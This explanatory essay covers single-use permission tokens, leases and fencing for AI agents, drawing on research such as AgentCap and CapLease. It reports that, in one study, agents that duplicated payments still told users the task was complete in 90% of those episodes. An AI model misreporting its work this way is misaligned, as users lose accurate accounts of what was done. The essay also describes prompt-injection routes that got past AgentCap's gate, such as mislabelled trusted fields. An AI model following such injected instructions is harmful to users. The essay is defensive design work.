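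In some systems, the issuer and the gate share a single secret. This is simpler and faster, but anyone who breaks into the gate can create tokens as well as check them.

In either design, the agent must not have access to the secret. A model might reveal anything in its context window, the text it is working from, if a malicious document contains instructions to do so. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* therefore puts private keys in a separate secure module, which returns signed results without exposing the keys to the model.

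### Why a signature does not prevent copying

A signature check is a calculation on the token's bits. A copy has the same bits, so the calculation gives the same answer, whether the gate is checking the token for the first time or the fiftieth. Miller and colleagues compare signed certificates from a system called SPKI to keys that people can copy but not forge. Altering a certificate invalidates its signature, but the holder can give copies to anyone.

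A locksmith may be able to copy a trapped key, but turning the key in a lock never produces a second one. A program that sends a token, by contrast, always sends a copy and may keep the original.

If the token names agent 17 as its holder, the gate can require the agent to prove its identity, for example by signing the request with its own private key. A thief who has only the token then cannot use it. Agent 17 could still present the token twice, so the gate also has to record which tokens it has accepted and refuse any that are presented again.

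This removes much of the convenience of a signature. A gate can check a signed token without contacting anyone, but the token alone does not show whether another gate has already accepted it. In *OIDCC appears to override single-use nature of auth code in RFC6749*, a discussion of the OpenID Connect login standard, a contributor says that strict one-time use "can be prohibitively difficult" for self-contained codes. It can also be hard with codes that servers look up, if the system is large and distributed. A reference token at least has an entry in a table, which the gate can delete after use. The IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the standard that protects web connections, makes a similar distinction between tickets that a server keeps in a database and can delete, and tickets that carry their own encrypted contents.

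### The steps of a single-use check

Suppose that an agent may delete last year's orders only after a backup. The complete procedure has six steps:

1. *Issue.* The backup program reports success. The issuer creates a token for this deletion, with a new identifier, and gives it to the agent.
2. *Present.* The agent calls the deletion function and sends the token with the call.
3. *Verify.* The gate checks the signature, or finds the random number in its table. It compares the action and resource in the token with those in the call, checks that the caller is the named holder, and checks that the token has not expired. If anything is wrong, it refuses the call.
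4. *Consume.* In one indivisible operation, the gate confirms that nobody has used the token and marks it as used. If somebody has used it, the gate refuses the call.
5. *Execute.* The gate runs the deletion.
6. *Issue the next token.* If the deletion succeeds, the issuer creates a token for the following step, such as telling the accounts team that the old orders have moved to the archive.

The fourth and sixth steps resemble a key exchange box, which traps one key and releases another. The agent cannot perform the sixth step itself, just as an operator cannot cut a new key at the switchboard.

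OAuth has a similar exchange. After a user approves an application, the application receives a short-lived, single-use code, which it trades for an access token. If the code arrives again, the server must refuse it and should, where possible, revoke the tokens already issued for that code, because someone may have stolen it.

OAuth can also replace a long-lived credential, called a refresh token, each time the application uses it. If a thief copies the current refresh token, both the thief and the real application will eventually try to use it, and whichever is second will present a token the server has already replaced. The server has no way to identify the thief, so it cancels the whole authorisation, and the real application has to request a new one. This is an advantage over physical keys, because a copied key in a toolbox gives no such warning.

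The gate marks the token as used in the fourth step and runs the action in the fifth, so if it crashes between them, the token is used up and the action may never happen. If the order were reversed, a crash between the steps would leave the token unmarked, and a later attempt could run the action again. For a payment or a deletion, failing to act is usually better than acting twice, since someone can check what happened and try again.

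Strict single use inconveniences honest users. In *Authorization code reuse and OAuth 2.1*, a debate on the standard's mailing list, one participant defended letting applications reuse a code because connections fail, servers stop halfway through a request and people press the refresh button. Another agreed and added that one-time use takes more work to implement. They were discussing codes that had another safeguard against theft. The case for reuse is weaker for an agent's payment because, as well as theft, there is a risk that an honest agent pays twice. An agent may also ask for another token after a failure. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that such reissued tokens can repeat an action that the user authorised once, a problem discussed in a later section.

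### When two requests arrive together

A programmer might write the fourth step as two operations, first checking whether the token is unused and then marking it as used. This works in a simple test, where one request follows another. But suppose an agent sends a £500 payment, gets no immediate reply and sends it again with the same token, and two servers handle the requests at almost the same time.

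| Moment | First request | Second request | Record of the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads "unused" | | Unused |
| 2 | | Reads "unused" | Unused |
| 3 | Marks it as used | | Used |
| 4 | | Marks it as used | Used |
| 5 | Pays £500 | Pays £500 | Used |

The supplier receives £1,000, although both servers followed their instructions. The record was out of date by the time the second server acted on it. Faster servers would shorten the gap between reading and marking but would not eliminate it.

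An atomic operation combines the reading and the marking so that no other request can come between them. *Authorization code single-use and cascade revoke*, from oid4pay's developer documentation, explains that oid4pay stores each code for 60 seconds in Redis, a fast database, and redeems it with a command that returns the entry and deletes it in one operation. A second request finds no entry and alerts the engineer on call.

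Signed tokens need a different method, since there may be no entry to delete. The gate can add each token's identifier to a table that does not allow duplicates, so only the first attempt to insert an identifier succeeds, however close together the attempts arrive. The gate can remove an identifier after its token expires, because it would refuse an expired token anyway. With a thousand tokens a second and a lifetime of 30 seconds, the table would hold about 30,000 identifiers, which is very little for a modern database.

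All the servers have to use the same table, because if each had its own, an agent could use the token once at every server. Two people at opposite ends of a plant can't turn the same physical key at the same time, but software has to enforce that limit by checking every request against the shared table. If the gate can't reach the table, it has to refuse calls or risk accepting a token twice.

Tests can easily miss this kind of failure. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), a gate refused all 452 tokens that it received a second time immediately after their first use. That is good evidence that the gate remembered used tokens. But the test ran in a single process, and each second attempt followed the first, so it did not show what would happen with simultaneous requests to two servers. (The gate was outside the model, which matters because a model can ignore a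 token that only appears in its instructions.)

### Single use inside one program

A compiler can prevent some double uses within one program before the program runs. A *linear type* requires the program to use a value exactly once, so the compiler rejects a program that passes a linear token to one function and then to another. The programming language Rust applies a slightly weaker rule to most values that a programmer has not made copyable. Such a value can go unused, but after a function takes ownership of it, the code that passed it can no longer use it.

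This could be useful inside a gate. Suppose the atomic step produces a value called a permit, no other code can create one, and the deletion function accepts only a permit. When the program compiles, the compiler checks every path through the gate for code that might delete twice on one permit, so the gate needs no extra record for the permit when it runs.

The compiler's guarantee that a token is used only once holds only within the program it compiled. A program has to turn a token into bytes to send it across a network, and the compiler's rule does not apply to copies of those bytes in a log, a message queue or an agent's context window. The receiving program may come from a different compiler or have no such rule. An operator might also restore the sending program from a state saved before it used the token. An agent's tool calls are text, and no compiler prevents a model from writing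 the same text twice. The gate therefore still has to keep a record of token use at run time when tokens pass between programs.

### AgentCap as a worked example

AgentCap, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built at Virginia Tech, combines most of these ideas. The agent's calls go through a wrapper around the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A policy engine acts as the issuer, and an authorisation gateway acts as the gate.

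Each token has 13 fields. Eight record an identifier, the agent, the action, the resource, the session, the model's declared purpose, and the times of issue and expiry. The other five record the agent's trust score, the initial number of permitted calls, prerequisites, forbidden combinations with other permissions, and an entry in the audit log. The policy engine signs all the fields. The gateway then checks the signature and compares the agent, action and resource with those in the call. It also checks whether the token has expired, whether anyone has revoked it, and how many calls remain, all of which can change after signing.

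The gateway therefore keeps the remaining count, because a signature can protect only the original number. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not describe how the gateway reduces that count when two calls arrive together, so it is unclear whether a budget of one would still allow only one call in the race shown in the table above.

#### A permission to send money

The paper's example policy for a banking agent includes a permission called `send_money`, which allows one call and lasts 30 seconds. The model has to declare that the call is to pay a bill or send a payment. The agent also needs a trust score of at least 0.8 and a valid token for `get_balance` from the same session. Holding that token does not necessarily mean that the agent has read the balance.

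Under the policy, the engine also refuses a payment if the recipient's details came only from untrusted text, such as a note in a transaction record. The payment can go ahead if the user's own request contains the same details. The declared purpose is a much weaker check, because the model supplies it and an attacker could presumably tell the model what to declare.

An agent's trust score starts at 0.8 by default, and each refusal or other anomaly multiplies it by 0.7. A single refusal lowers it to 0.56, which is too low to send money. Three anomalies in a row lower it to about 0.27, at which point AgentCap revokes all the agent's permissions. A normal result closes only 1% of the gap between the current score and 1, so after one refusal the agent would need 79 normal results to get back to 0.8. One harmless mistake could therefore block the agent's payments for the rest of the session.

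#### The results

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with two OpenAI models on two sets of prompt-injection attacks. AgentDojo has 949 attacked tasks involving banking, travel, Slack and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's action. Utility is the share of attacked cases in which the agent still completes the user's task.

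| Test and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Utility without AgentCap | Utility with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

Each figure comes from a single run. The falls in attack success are much too large to be due to chance, but the small changes in utility on AgentDojo could easily be due to it. On InjecAgent, AgentCap clearly prevented some legitimate work. It also reduced the share of completed tasks by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no attack.

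Progent is an earlier system in which the model writes the policy for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it completed 59.64% of the users' tasks under attack, fewer than with AgentCap, and more attacks succeeded. Its policies often allowed only the values that the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

The gate had gaps, despite the zeros for GPT-5.4. Some of the successful attacks on GPT-4o only required the model to write something, which a check on tools cannot prevent. Others used details that the policy did not protect, or put false details in a field not marked as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao froze the policies before the tests, so the same gaps were presumably there for GPT-5.4, but it did not propose calls that would have used them. The benchmarks also predate AgentCap, so their attacks were not designed to exploit its policies.

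Limiting the number of calls seems to account for very little of the improvement. In a smaller test, AgentCap completed the intended work and blocked all three malicious calls. A version that checked only lifetimes and call budgets let eight calls through before the budget ran out. A budget of one would have let only one call through, but the attacker could have made that call.

#### The policy has to be right

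AgentCap includes a tool that checks a policy before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could obtain permission to delete a customer, because the prerequisites for that permission conflicted with the list of forbidden combinations. This is the same kind of deadlock as in the case of the two isolators that each needed the other's key.

The tool cannot check whether the policy describes the job correctly. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo policies from the descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, so they knew in advance what users would ask for. A company's policy writer would have to guess, and would probably block more legitimate requests or leave more gaps. AgentCap also applies the labels in the policy without checking them. If someone marks a field as trusted when strangers can write in it, the engine will approve a payment to an attacker's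 account and sign a valid token for it.

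## Whether a token proves a step was done and keeps it done

The case for treating a token like a trapped key rests on a short argument:

1. The issuer creates a token for step two only after step one has succeeded.
2. The gate refuses to run step two without that token.
3. So whenever step two runs, step one has already succeeded.

The conclusion follows, provided nobody can forge the token or run step two some other way. The token also has to name the specific job, or an agent could use the token from yesterday's backup to delete today's table. Under these conditions, tokens enforce order as strictly as keys do. They would rule out a mistake like the one at the wood mill, where the padlocks came off in the wrong order.

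But the conclusion is only about the past. The proof for the breaker and the doors was in the present tense throughout: a door is open, so the breaker is locked open now. If *t* is the moment when step two runs, the difference is this:

- With a token, step one succeeded at some time before *t*.
- With a trapped key, the result of step one still holds at *t*, and will hold until the key goes back.

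The argument also takes for granted that the issuer can tell whether step one succeeded.

### Permission to act and evidence of the result

A trapped-key lock releases its key because the switch has moved, so it can release the key falsely only if its metal parts are worn, broken or badly fitted. A token issuer has no such physical connection to a backup. It creates a token if a report from another program satisfies a rule. This is closer to control interlocking, where the key only sends a signal, than to a bolt on the main handle.

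How much the token proves depends on which report the issuer reads.

| What the issuer reads | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The agent's message that the backup is finished | The agent may never have run it |
| The backup program's report of success | The program may have copied the wrong table, or an empty one |
| The size and hash of the stored file | The file may be intact but impossible to restore |
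| A test restore whose rows match the original | The original may have changed since the copy |

Each check takes more work than the one above it, and restoring a large database could take hours. Whichever report the issuer uses should come straight from the program that produced it, because the agent could alter or make up a report that it passes on. A missing report should count as a failure, for the same reason that Energy Queensland had to reverse the signal in its relay.

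A lock responds only to the position of a handle, which was not enough at the cement plant in Nevada. Software can do a test restore and compare the restored table with the original row by row, so a token issued after that check can be better evidence than a key. But the gate cannot distinguish it from a token issued carelessly, which is almost no evidence, because both have valid signatures.

AgentCap's rule for prerequisites is easy to mistake for a check that an earlier step was done. The banking policy's payment permission, for example, requires only a valid token for reading the balance. The policy engine issues each token before the call runs, so this could happen:

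1. The agent asks to read the balance and receives a token.
2. It never makes the call, or the call fails because the bank's server is down.
3. It asks to send money. The engine finds a valid token for reading the balance and issues one for the payment.
4. The gateway checks the payment token and forwards the call.

Every check passes, even though the agent has not seen the balance. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe prerequisites as a way to encode the information-gathering that should come before a write, but the rule ensures only that the agent had permission to gather the information.

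The check might even pass the wrong agent. The gateway counts the calls left on each token, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not specify whether a token with none left still satisfies a prerequisite. If it doesn't, and the balance token allows only one call, an agent that has read the balance would fail the check and an agent that hasn't would pass.

A receipt would fix both problems. The gateway already handles the result of every call, so it could sign a receipt when the balance arrives, and the engine could require the receipt instead of the permission. AgentCap uses the outcomes of calls to adjust the agent's trust score, not to issue receipts.

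Permission can also depend on something unrelated to the previous step. In *Insuring Every Action*, a token means that a cautious estimate of the possible loss fits within a reserve budget. The paper's database test replayed the same 360 recorded runs at several budgets. No run carried out a destructive action, such as dropping a table, with a budget of 6,250 units, but 53.3% did with 6,500. The agents proposed the same actions each time, so the extra tokens came from the larger budget rather than better evidence that the data was safe to delete.

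### How valid tokens can lose 1,200 orders

Suppose the issuer's evidence is perfect. An online shop has asked an agent to rebuild its orders table in a new format. The agent has to pause writes (stop new orders from entering the table), back up the table, delete it, and fill a new one from the backup. It receives a token that permits the backup after it pauses writes, and one that permits the deletion after it makes the backup.

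| Time | What happens | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent pauses writes | The issuer creates the backup token |
| 14:01 | The backup starts | The gate consumes the backup token |
| 14:09 | The backup finishes, and a test restore matches | The issuer creates the deletion token |
| 14:10 | A monitoring program notices ten minutes without orders and resumes writes | None needed |
| 14:15 | The agent deletes the old table | The gate consumes the deletion token |

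Orders arrive at 240 rows a minute. Between 14:10 and 14:15 the table gains

*240 rows a minute × 5 minutes = 1,200 rows*,

none of which are in the backup. The deletion destroys them.

Both tokens were genuine, unexpired and used once. What each token certified was also true, since writes had been paused before the backup and the backup had succeeded before the deletion. But the deletion was safe only if writes were still paused, and nothing in the scheme required that. The monitoring program needed no token to resume writes because nobody had thought of that as part of the job.

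A shorter lifetime for the deletion token would reduce the loss. If the token expired after 30 seconds, as in AgentCap's payment example, at most 120 rows could arrive between the backup and the deletion, provided the issuer checked the backup again before replacing an expired token. If the issuer relied on the old report of success, the agent could keep renewing its permission while the backup became more out of date.

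After a lock traps a key or a gate consumes a token, the holder can no longer use it. The trapped key still exists, though, and the machine it came from cannot move without it. Consuming a token does not keep writes paused, because the function that resumes them does not require the token.

### Making the later steps give the token back

The remedy is to lock the reverse step. Pausing writes should release a token, W, and the function that resumes writes should require W to run. The monitoring program does not have W, so its call at 14:10 fails.

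W alone is not quite enough. After the backup, the agent could use W to resume writes, pause them again an hour later, and delete the table, relying on the old backup. A physical scheme prevents this by linking the keys. In the earlier sequence, the isolator trapped key A while key B was out. The backup step can do the same by taking W, releasing a second token, B, and returning W only in exchange for B.

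| Step | Where W is | Where B is | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service | Write gate | Backup gate | On |
| Pause writes | Agent | Backup gate | Off |
| Back up the old table | Backup gate | Agent | Off |
| Delete the old table | Backup gate | Deletion gate, then agent | Off |
| Fill the new table | Backup gate | Loading gate, then agent | Off |
| Return B and take W | Agent | Backup gate | Off |
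| Resume writes | Write gate | Backup gate | On |

A running deletion now proves that writes are still off. While it runs, B is at the deletion gate. Without B, the backup gate cannot release W, and without W at the write gate, writes stay off. No orders can therefore arrive between the backup and the deletion, however long the gap is.

B can protect the backup too. If the function that removes old backups also refuses to run while B is away, nobody can use it to delete the only copy of the orders before the new table is ready.

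A program can copy a token's bits, so a shared table has to record where the token is. When the agent hands W to the backup gate, one atomic operation changes the holder from the agent to the gate. The write gate checks that entry and ignores any copy of W still in the agent's log. The table for single-use tokens instead records which ones are spent.

Programmers have long used such records, which they call locks, but many software locks don't block access to what they protect. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a lock service that Google built. Its locks are advisory, which means that a lock on a file conflicts only with other attempts to take the same lock. A program can still change the file without taking the lock.

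Google rejected mandatory locks for three reasons. Many of the locks protected resources in other services, which Google would have had to modify. Staff also needed to reach locked files for debugging. And Burrows saw little extra safety in mandatory checks, since faulty or malicious programs have plenty of chances to corrupt data when no lock is held. These are good reasons when programmers write their own checks for the lock, but the shop's monitoring program would not have checked. For W to work like a key, the write gate itself has to require it.

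### When the holder crashes

Holding the state can prolong an outage. If the agent crashes at 14:12 while holding B, the old orders are safe, but writes stay off and the shop turns away 240 orders a minute until somebody intervenes. The key that fell down a drain caused the same kind of trouble, although people can search for a key. Here an administrator would have to edit the shared table by hand, which amounts to an override.

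A lease avoids the wait. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define it as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. They designed it for workstations that keep local copies of files from a central server. While a workstation holds a lease on a file, the server blocks changes to that file unless the workstation approves them.

In the paper's example, a workstation fetches a typesetting program with a lease of 10 seconds. If it needs the program again 5 seconds later, it can use its own copy without asking the server. If somebody wants to install a new version, the server delays the change until every leaseholder has approved it. A workstation that has crashed cannot approve anything, but its lease soon runs out and the installation goes ahead, so the crash causes a short delay but no error.

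Short leases limit that delay but need more renewals. Gray and Cheriton estimated the extra traffic from a record of file use made while they recompiled a file server. Checking with the server at every use accounted for 30% of its traffic. A 10-second lease removed nine-tenths of those messages, leaving total traffic 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. The record came from a single workstation, so they had to calculate the effects of sharing files between several.

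A backup takes minutes, so the shop would need a longer lease or an agent that renews it. Renewal should depend on progress in the job. If a background program renews the lease automatically, an agent stuck in a loop could keep the shop closed indefinitely, just as a crashed agent could if there were no lease.

Leases also rely on clocks. The server starts the term when it sends the lease, but the holder receives it a little later, and their clocks may not agree. The holder should therefore count on less time:

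*usable term = server's term − time to send and process the message − allowance for clock error*.

If the message takes 0.1 seconds and the clocks may differ by half a second, the holder can rely on a 10-second lease for 9.4 seconds. A slow clock at the holder or a fast one at the server is dangerous, because the holder may continue after the server has given someone else access. A fast clock at the holder only causes extra messages, because the holder stops early.

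#### A request that arrives too late

Even with accurate clocks, the main difficulty remains that a request sent during a lease can arrive after it ends. Suppose an agent has a lease that pauses writes until 14:15. At 14:14:50 the agent checks that it has ten seconds left and sends the deletion, but the network delays the request by 90 seconds. The monitoring program resumes writes at 14:15, and orders arrive at four a second. The deletion reaches the database at 14:16:20 and destroys 320 new orders.

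A delay like this is unusual but possible. Kleppmann (2016), in a critique of a locking method called Redlock, cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. Programs can also pause without warning, for instance while the system reclaims memory, and some of these pauses have lasted minutes. HBase, a widely used database, once had this fault.

Kleppmann explains that checking the lease again just before the write does not solve the problem, because the pause can happen between the check and the write. Moving the check from the agent to the gate shortens that gap, but the gate is also a program that can pause.

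If the shop doesn't use a lease, a crashed agent can block the system indefinitely. But if a lease expires during a step, the state that the step relies on can change before the step is finished. A mechanical key never expires, so the designers of key schemes evidently preferred delay to that risk.

### Fencing numbers

The standard remedy is to let the lease lapse but refuse whatever its former holder sends afterwards. Each time somebody acquires the lease, the lock service gives out a number higher than the last, called a fencing token. Kleppmann illustrates it with two clients:

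1. Client 1 acquires the lease with number 33, then pauses until the lease has expired.
2. Client 2 acquires it with number 34 and writes to the storage server, including its number in the request.
3. Client 1 wakes up and sends its own write with number 33.
4. The storage server has already processed a request with number 34, so it refuses 33.

This scheme is safe only if the storage server compares the numbers, because client 1 still acts as if it holds the lease. Its safety doesn't depend on how long the pause lasts or on any clock. The etcd project, which makes a data store for coordinating servers, provides a small demonstration that reproduces the fault and then prevents it with this scheme.

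Google's lock service had used the same idea a decade earlier. A lock's holder could request a "sequencer", a string containing the lock's name, whether it was shared or exclusive, and its current number. The holder sent the sequencer with each request, and the receiving server was supposed to refuse the request if the sequencer was out of date. For servers that could not check sequencers, the service kept a lock unavailable for up to one minute after its holder failed. Burrows calls this delay imperfect, and a 90-second hold-up like GitHub's could have outlasted it.

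The shop needs an extra precaution. In Kleppmann's example, client 2's write gives the storage server number 34. But customers' orders carry no fencing number, so the highest number in the database would still be 33 when the late deletion arrived, and the database would accept the deletion. The function that resumes writes therefore has to take number 34 and record it in the database before the first new order goes in.

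The database must also compare the number and delete the table in a single transaction (a group of operations that takes effect completely or not at all, without interference from other operations). A deletion that runs in batches would need this check in every batch. Even then, fencing only blocks late steps, so if the lease ends after one batch has been deleted, the check will stop the next batch but will not restore the first.

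#### A stale check at Amazon

A check made too early caused a large outage at Amazon's cloud business on 19 and 20 October 2025. No AI agent was involved. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), one program regularly produced plans for the network addresses of the database service DynamoDB, and three copies of a second program applied them. Before applying a plan, each copy checked once that it was newer than the plan in use.

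One copy ran into unusual delays after its check, while another applied a much newer plan everywhere and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. The other copy's clean-up then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the service. Customers in the region could not open new connections to DynamoDB for almost three hours, and operators had to repair the records by hand.

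Each update was a proper transaction, but the check on the plan's age was outside it. If every address had stored the number of its latest plan, and each transaction had compared that number with that of the plan it was applying, the old plan could not have replaced the new one.

The same outage also disrupted the leases on Amazon's physical servers. Each server needs a lease from a management system before it can accept new virtual machines, and renewing the lease requires DynamoDB. The leases ran out while DynamoDB was down. Expiry failed in the safe direction, since customers could not start new virtual machines but running ones were unaffected. Recovery was not automatic, however. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers needed leases at once that attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the management system, and AWS took three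 hours to restore all the leases.

### Checking the state again at the moment of use

A fencing number shows whether someone else has taken over the lease, but not whether the data has changed. A program may check something and then act on the old answer after the thing has changed, a weakness security researchers call "time of check to time of use". AgentCap's final checks on expiry and revocation cover only the permission, which can still be valid after the facts behind it have changed.

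*Insuring Every Action* deals with this by putting a hash of the observed state into the token. Its procedure has three stages:

1. *Quote.* The controlling program works out what the action would do, estimates the reserve it needs, and reads the relevant state. Nothing changes yet.
2. *Bind.* If the budget is large enough, the program sets the reserve aside and issues a token. The token contains a hash of the state that the quote relied on.
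3. *Commit.* The program that carries out the action compares the token's hash with the state as it is now. If they differ, the token is void. The agent has to get a new quote, or the system falls back on a safe default, which for a deletion is to log the proposal without carrying it out.

The token is also void if the action, the policy or the record of the budget has changed since the quote.

Two copies of the same data must give the same hash, or harmless differences in storage would invalidate good tokens. The framework therefore sorts tables and columns by name and rows by primary key, rounds decimal numbers to six places, and truncates timestamps to the millisecond before computing the hash. The paper reports unit tests for this procedure but leaves a full replay test for later.

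In the shop, a single order placed after the hash was computed would change the hash and stop the deletion. But *Insuring Every Action* computes the hash when the agent asks for the quote, which can be after the backup. If the agent asked at 14:14, the table would already contain 960 orders that were missing from the backup. If writes then stopped again, the hash would still match at 14:15 and the deletion would destroy all 960. The backup program should instead compute the hash from the rows it copied, so that the gate compares the table with the backup.

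The designer also has to decide what the hash covers. A hash of only the orders table will not change if somebody deletes the backup file, while a hash of the whole database would change, and void the token, whenever a customer updated a phone number. As with fencing, the comparison and the deletion have to be one transaction, or an order could be added between them.

A hash detects changes but doesn't prevent them. At 240 rows a minute, the orders table changes every quarter of a second. Unless writes are paused, the agent would have to keep repeating the backup and would probably never find the table unchanged. The shop therefore needs W and B to prevent changes to the table, and the hash to detect any made some other way.

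Rechecking may be the only option for things that an agent's owner does not control. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that operate a web browser. A page can change between when the agent looks at it and when it clicks a button, so the click does something the agent didn't intend. The shop can't prevent such changes on another company's website the way it can lock its own table.

There is still little research on this weakness in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers about it. One covers browser agents and found the problem in all kinds of settings, across ten open-source agents and many real websites. The other, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), introduces a test of 66 realistic tasks in which a file or a reply from a service could change after the agent had checked it. Lilienthal and Hong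 combined three defences: rewriting the prompt, monitoring the state for changes, and fusing separate tools so that less can happen between calls. Together these reduced the share of runs with this weakness from 12% to 8%.

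## Whether single use keeps the number of permissions at one

A metal key can be in only one place at a time, but an agent can copy a token any number of times, and an issuer can create another whenever a program requests one.

Single use puts a rule in place of the metal, which is that the gate accepts each identifier once. Suppose that a user has allowed an action once and the issuer has created *n* tokens for it. The rule then guarantees only that

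*times the action runs ≤ n*.

An action allowed once can run twice in three ways. The agent may present the same token again, somebody else may use a copy, or the issuer may create a new token for a permission the agent has already used. A list of spent tokens helps with the first two but does not limit how many tokens the issuer creates.

### The same token, presented again

An atomic record of used tokens stops an agent from using one twice, if all gates share the record. Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, describes a design in which a local gate checks a signed pass just before an agent acts, and concedes that two regional databases can each accept the same copied pass. *Vouchsafe* (2026), a design for tokens that need no server, lets a token work repeatedly while it is valid, and relies on short lifetimes and revocation notices. *PACE* (2026) keeps the record of use in the gate's own store.

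Crashes make such a record more important. Many agent programs save their state so that the agent can resume from an earlier point, and the saved copy may still contain a token that the agent has since spent. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such tokens on a simulated approval service. The service accepted both of the spent tokens they tried when it checked only the signature, but rejected all spent tokens when it kept its own list of them.

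### A copy in other hands

Naming the holder in a token stops a thief from using it only if the gate also checks proof of identity. In ZeroGate, a trusted program supplies the holder's name, and Wang points out that comparing two names does not authenticate whoever presents the token.

Agents also copy tokens legitimately, when one agent gives part of a job to another. In AgentCap, the new token must be for the same action and resource as the original, and its budget and lifetime cannot exceed the original's. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao state this as a comparison between each new token and its parent, which on its own would let a token for one payment produce two tokens for one payment each.

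Zhu and Wang (2026) make the general point in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that a limit on what an agent may do can be copied to two workers without widening it, but both workers may then spend the same last dollar. They propose taking the budget from the parent before giving it to the child, just as a person who hands over a key no longer has it.

### A fresh token for an old permission

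The remaining failure needs no thief and no faulty gate. Xu and colleagues call it semantic replay, and their example is a payment of $500:

1. The user confirms the transfer, and the issuer creates a single-use token, *z₁*.
2. The gate accepts *z₁* and marks it as spent. The bank pays.
3. The network loses the bank's reply, so the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through.
4. The agent asks to make the transfer again. The issuer sees that *z₁* is spent and creates *z₂*.
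5. The gate finds that *z₂* is genuine, unexpired and unused. The bank pays another $500.

The gate has made no mistake. It accepts two tokens once each, so even atomic marking of spent tokens would not help.

### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents reach the fourth step. They tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions, each with four uncertain outcomes, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agent proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 runs (39.8%).

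| What the agent experienced | Runs with an equivalent repeated request |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

The rate for each model family was between 36% and 44%. An issuer that tracked only identifiers created a fresh token for all 4,036 requests, but this was guaranteed by its design, which gave it no basis for refusing. The 39.8% is the real finding. It comes from a test harness that always supplied an uncertain outcome, so it does not measure how many of a company's payments will go out twice.

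In a larger and slightly later experiment, Li (2026, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*) ran nine recent models through 25,930 simulated episodes involving payments, emails, tickets and similar tasks, and counted the duplicate actions that took effect. After a lost acknowledgement, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, because before retrying they checked whether it had already happened. The instructions had asked for everything to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence and retested six of the models, duplicates after faults that a lookup could resolve rose from 12% to 22%.

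Checking first whether the action has gone through does not help when the original request is still on its way. The agent finds nothing and tries again, and then both requests arrive. The same strong models duplicated the action in 56% of these episodes. They duplicated it in 74% of episodes where the network delivered one request twice, since they received no error indicating a problem.

Li also proves that lookups, however many the agent makes, cannot solve this without a known limit on how late a request may arrive. When a request times out and the lookup finds nothing, the request may have vanished or may still arrive two hours later. The agent cannot tell which, so if it would retry within an hour when the request has vanished, it will also retry when the request is only late, and cause a duplicate. Waiting longer protects against longer delays, but where delays ranged from 40 seconds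 to two hours, even a one-hour wait left duplicates in 16% of episodes.

The user might not find out about a duplicate. In 90% of the main experiment's episodes with one, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### One record for each confirmation

CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues propose, counts confirmations instead of tokens. When a user approves an action, a database that they call a ledger creates one record containing:

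- the action, which means the user, the operation, all its details and the resource it affects
- the identifier of the user's confirmation
- the budget, which is the number of times the action may run.

The ledger does not allow two records with the same action and confirmation. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record and no new budget. The record also contains the agent's identity, the session and the task, but these only restrict who may use it, so starting a new session does not create a new permission.

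Each permitted use then passes through three states.

| State | What has happened | After a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | The user has confirmed the transfer | Nobody has contacted the bank, so the transfer can start or the user can revoke it |
| Prepared | The gate has admitted the transfer, and the bank may or may not have paid | The gate repeats the request with the same idempotency key |
| Committed | The bank's receipt has arrived and matches the key | The transfer is over, and this use cannot start again |

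The change from issued to prepared is atomic, so only one of several simultaneous requests can succeed. This change also creates the idempotency key, which lets the bank recognise a repeated request and return the first result instead of paying again. CapLease computes the key from the record's number, the number of the use and the tool's name, so a retry always produces the same key.

With the six-step check described earlier, a crash could result in no payment or two payments. CapLease avoids both by writing the prepared state to the database before the gate calls the bank. The retry then makes the payment if the gate crashed before the call, and only fetches the receipt if it crashed afterward.

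For a budget of *b*, Xu and colleagues prove that

*effects ≤ admissions ≤ uses issued ≤ b*.

The ledger enforces the last two inequalities, but the first depends on the bank. Replacing the receiving service with one that ignored idempotency keys made duplicates reappear, although the ledger still admitted each use only once.

#### Keeping the idempotency key the same

Idempotency keys are useful even without a ledger. When Li's simulated services accepted them for every action, agents attached one in 98% of episodes with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. When agents retried a delayed request with its original key, none of the 432 retries caused a duplicate. Two agents made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates.

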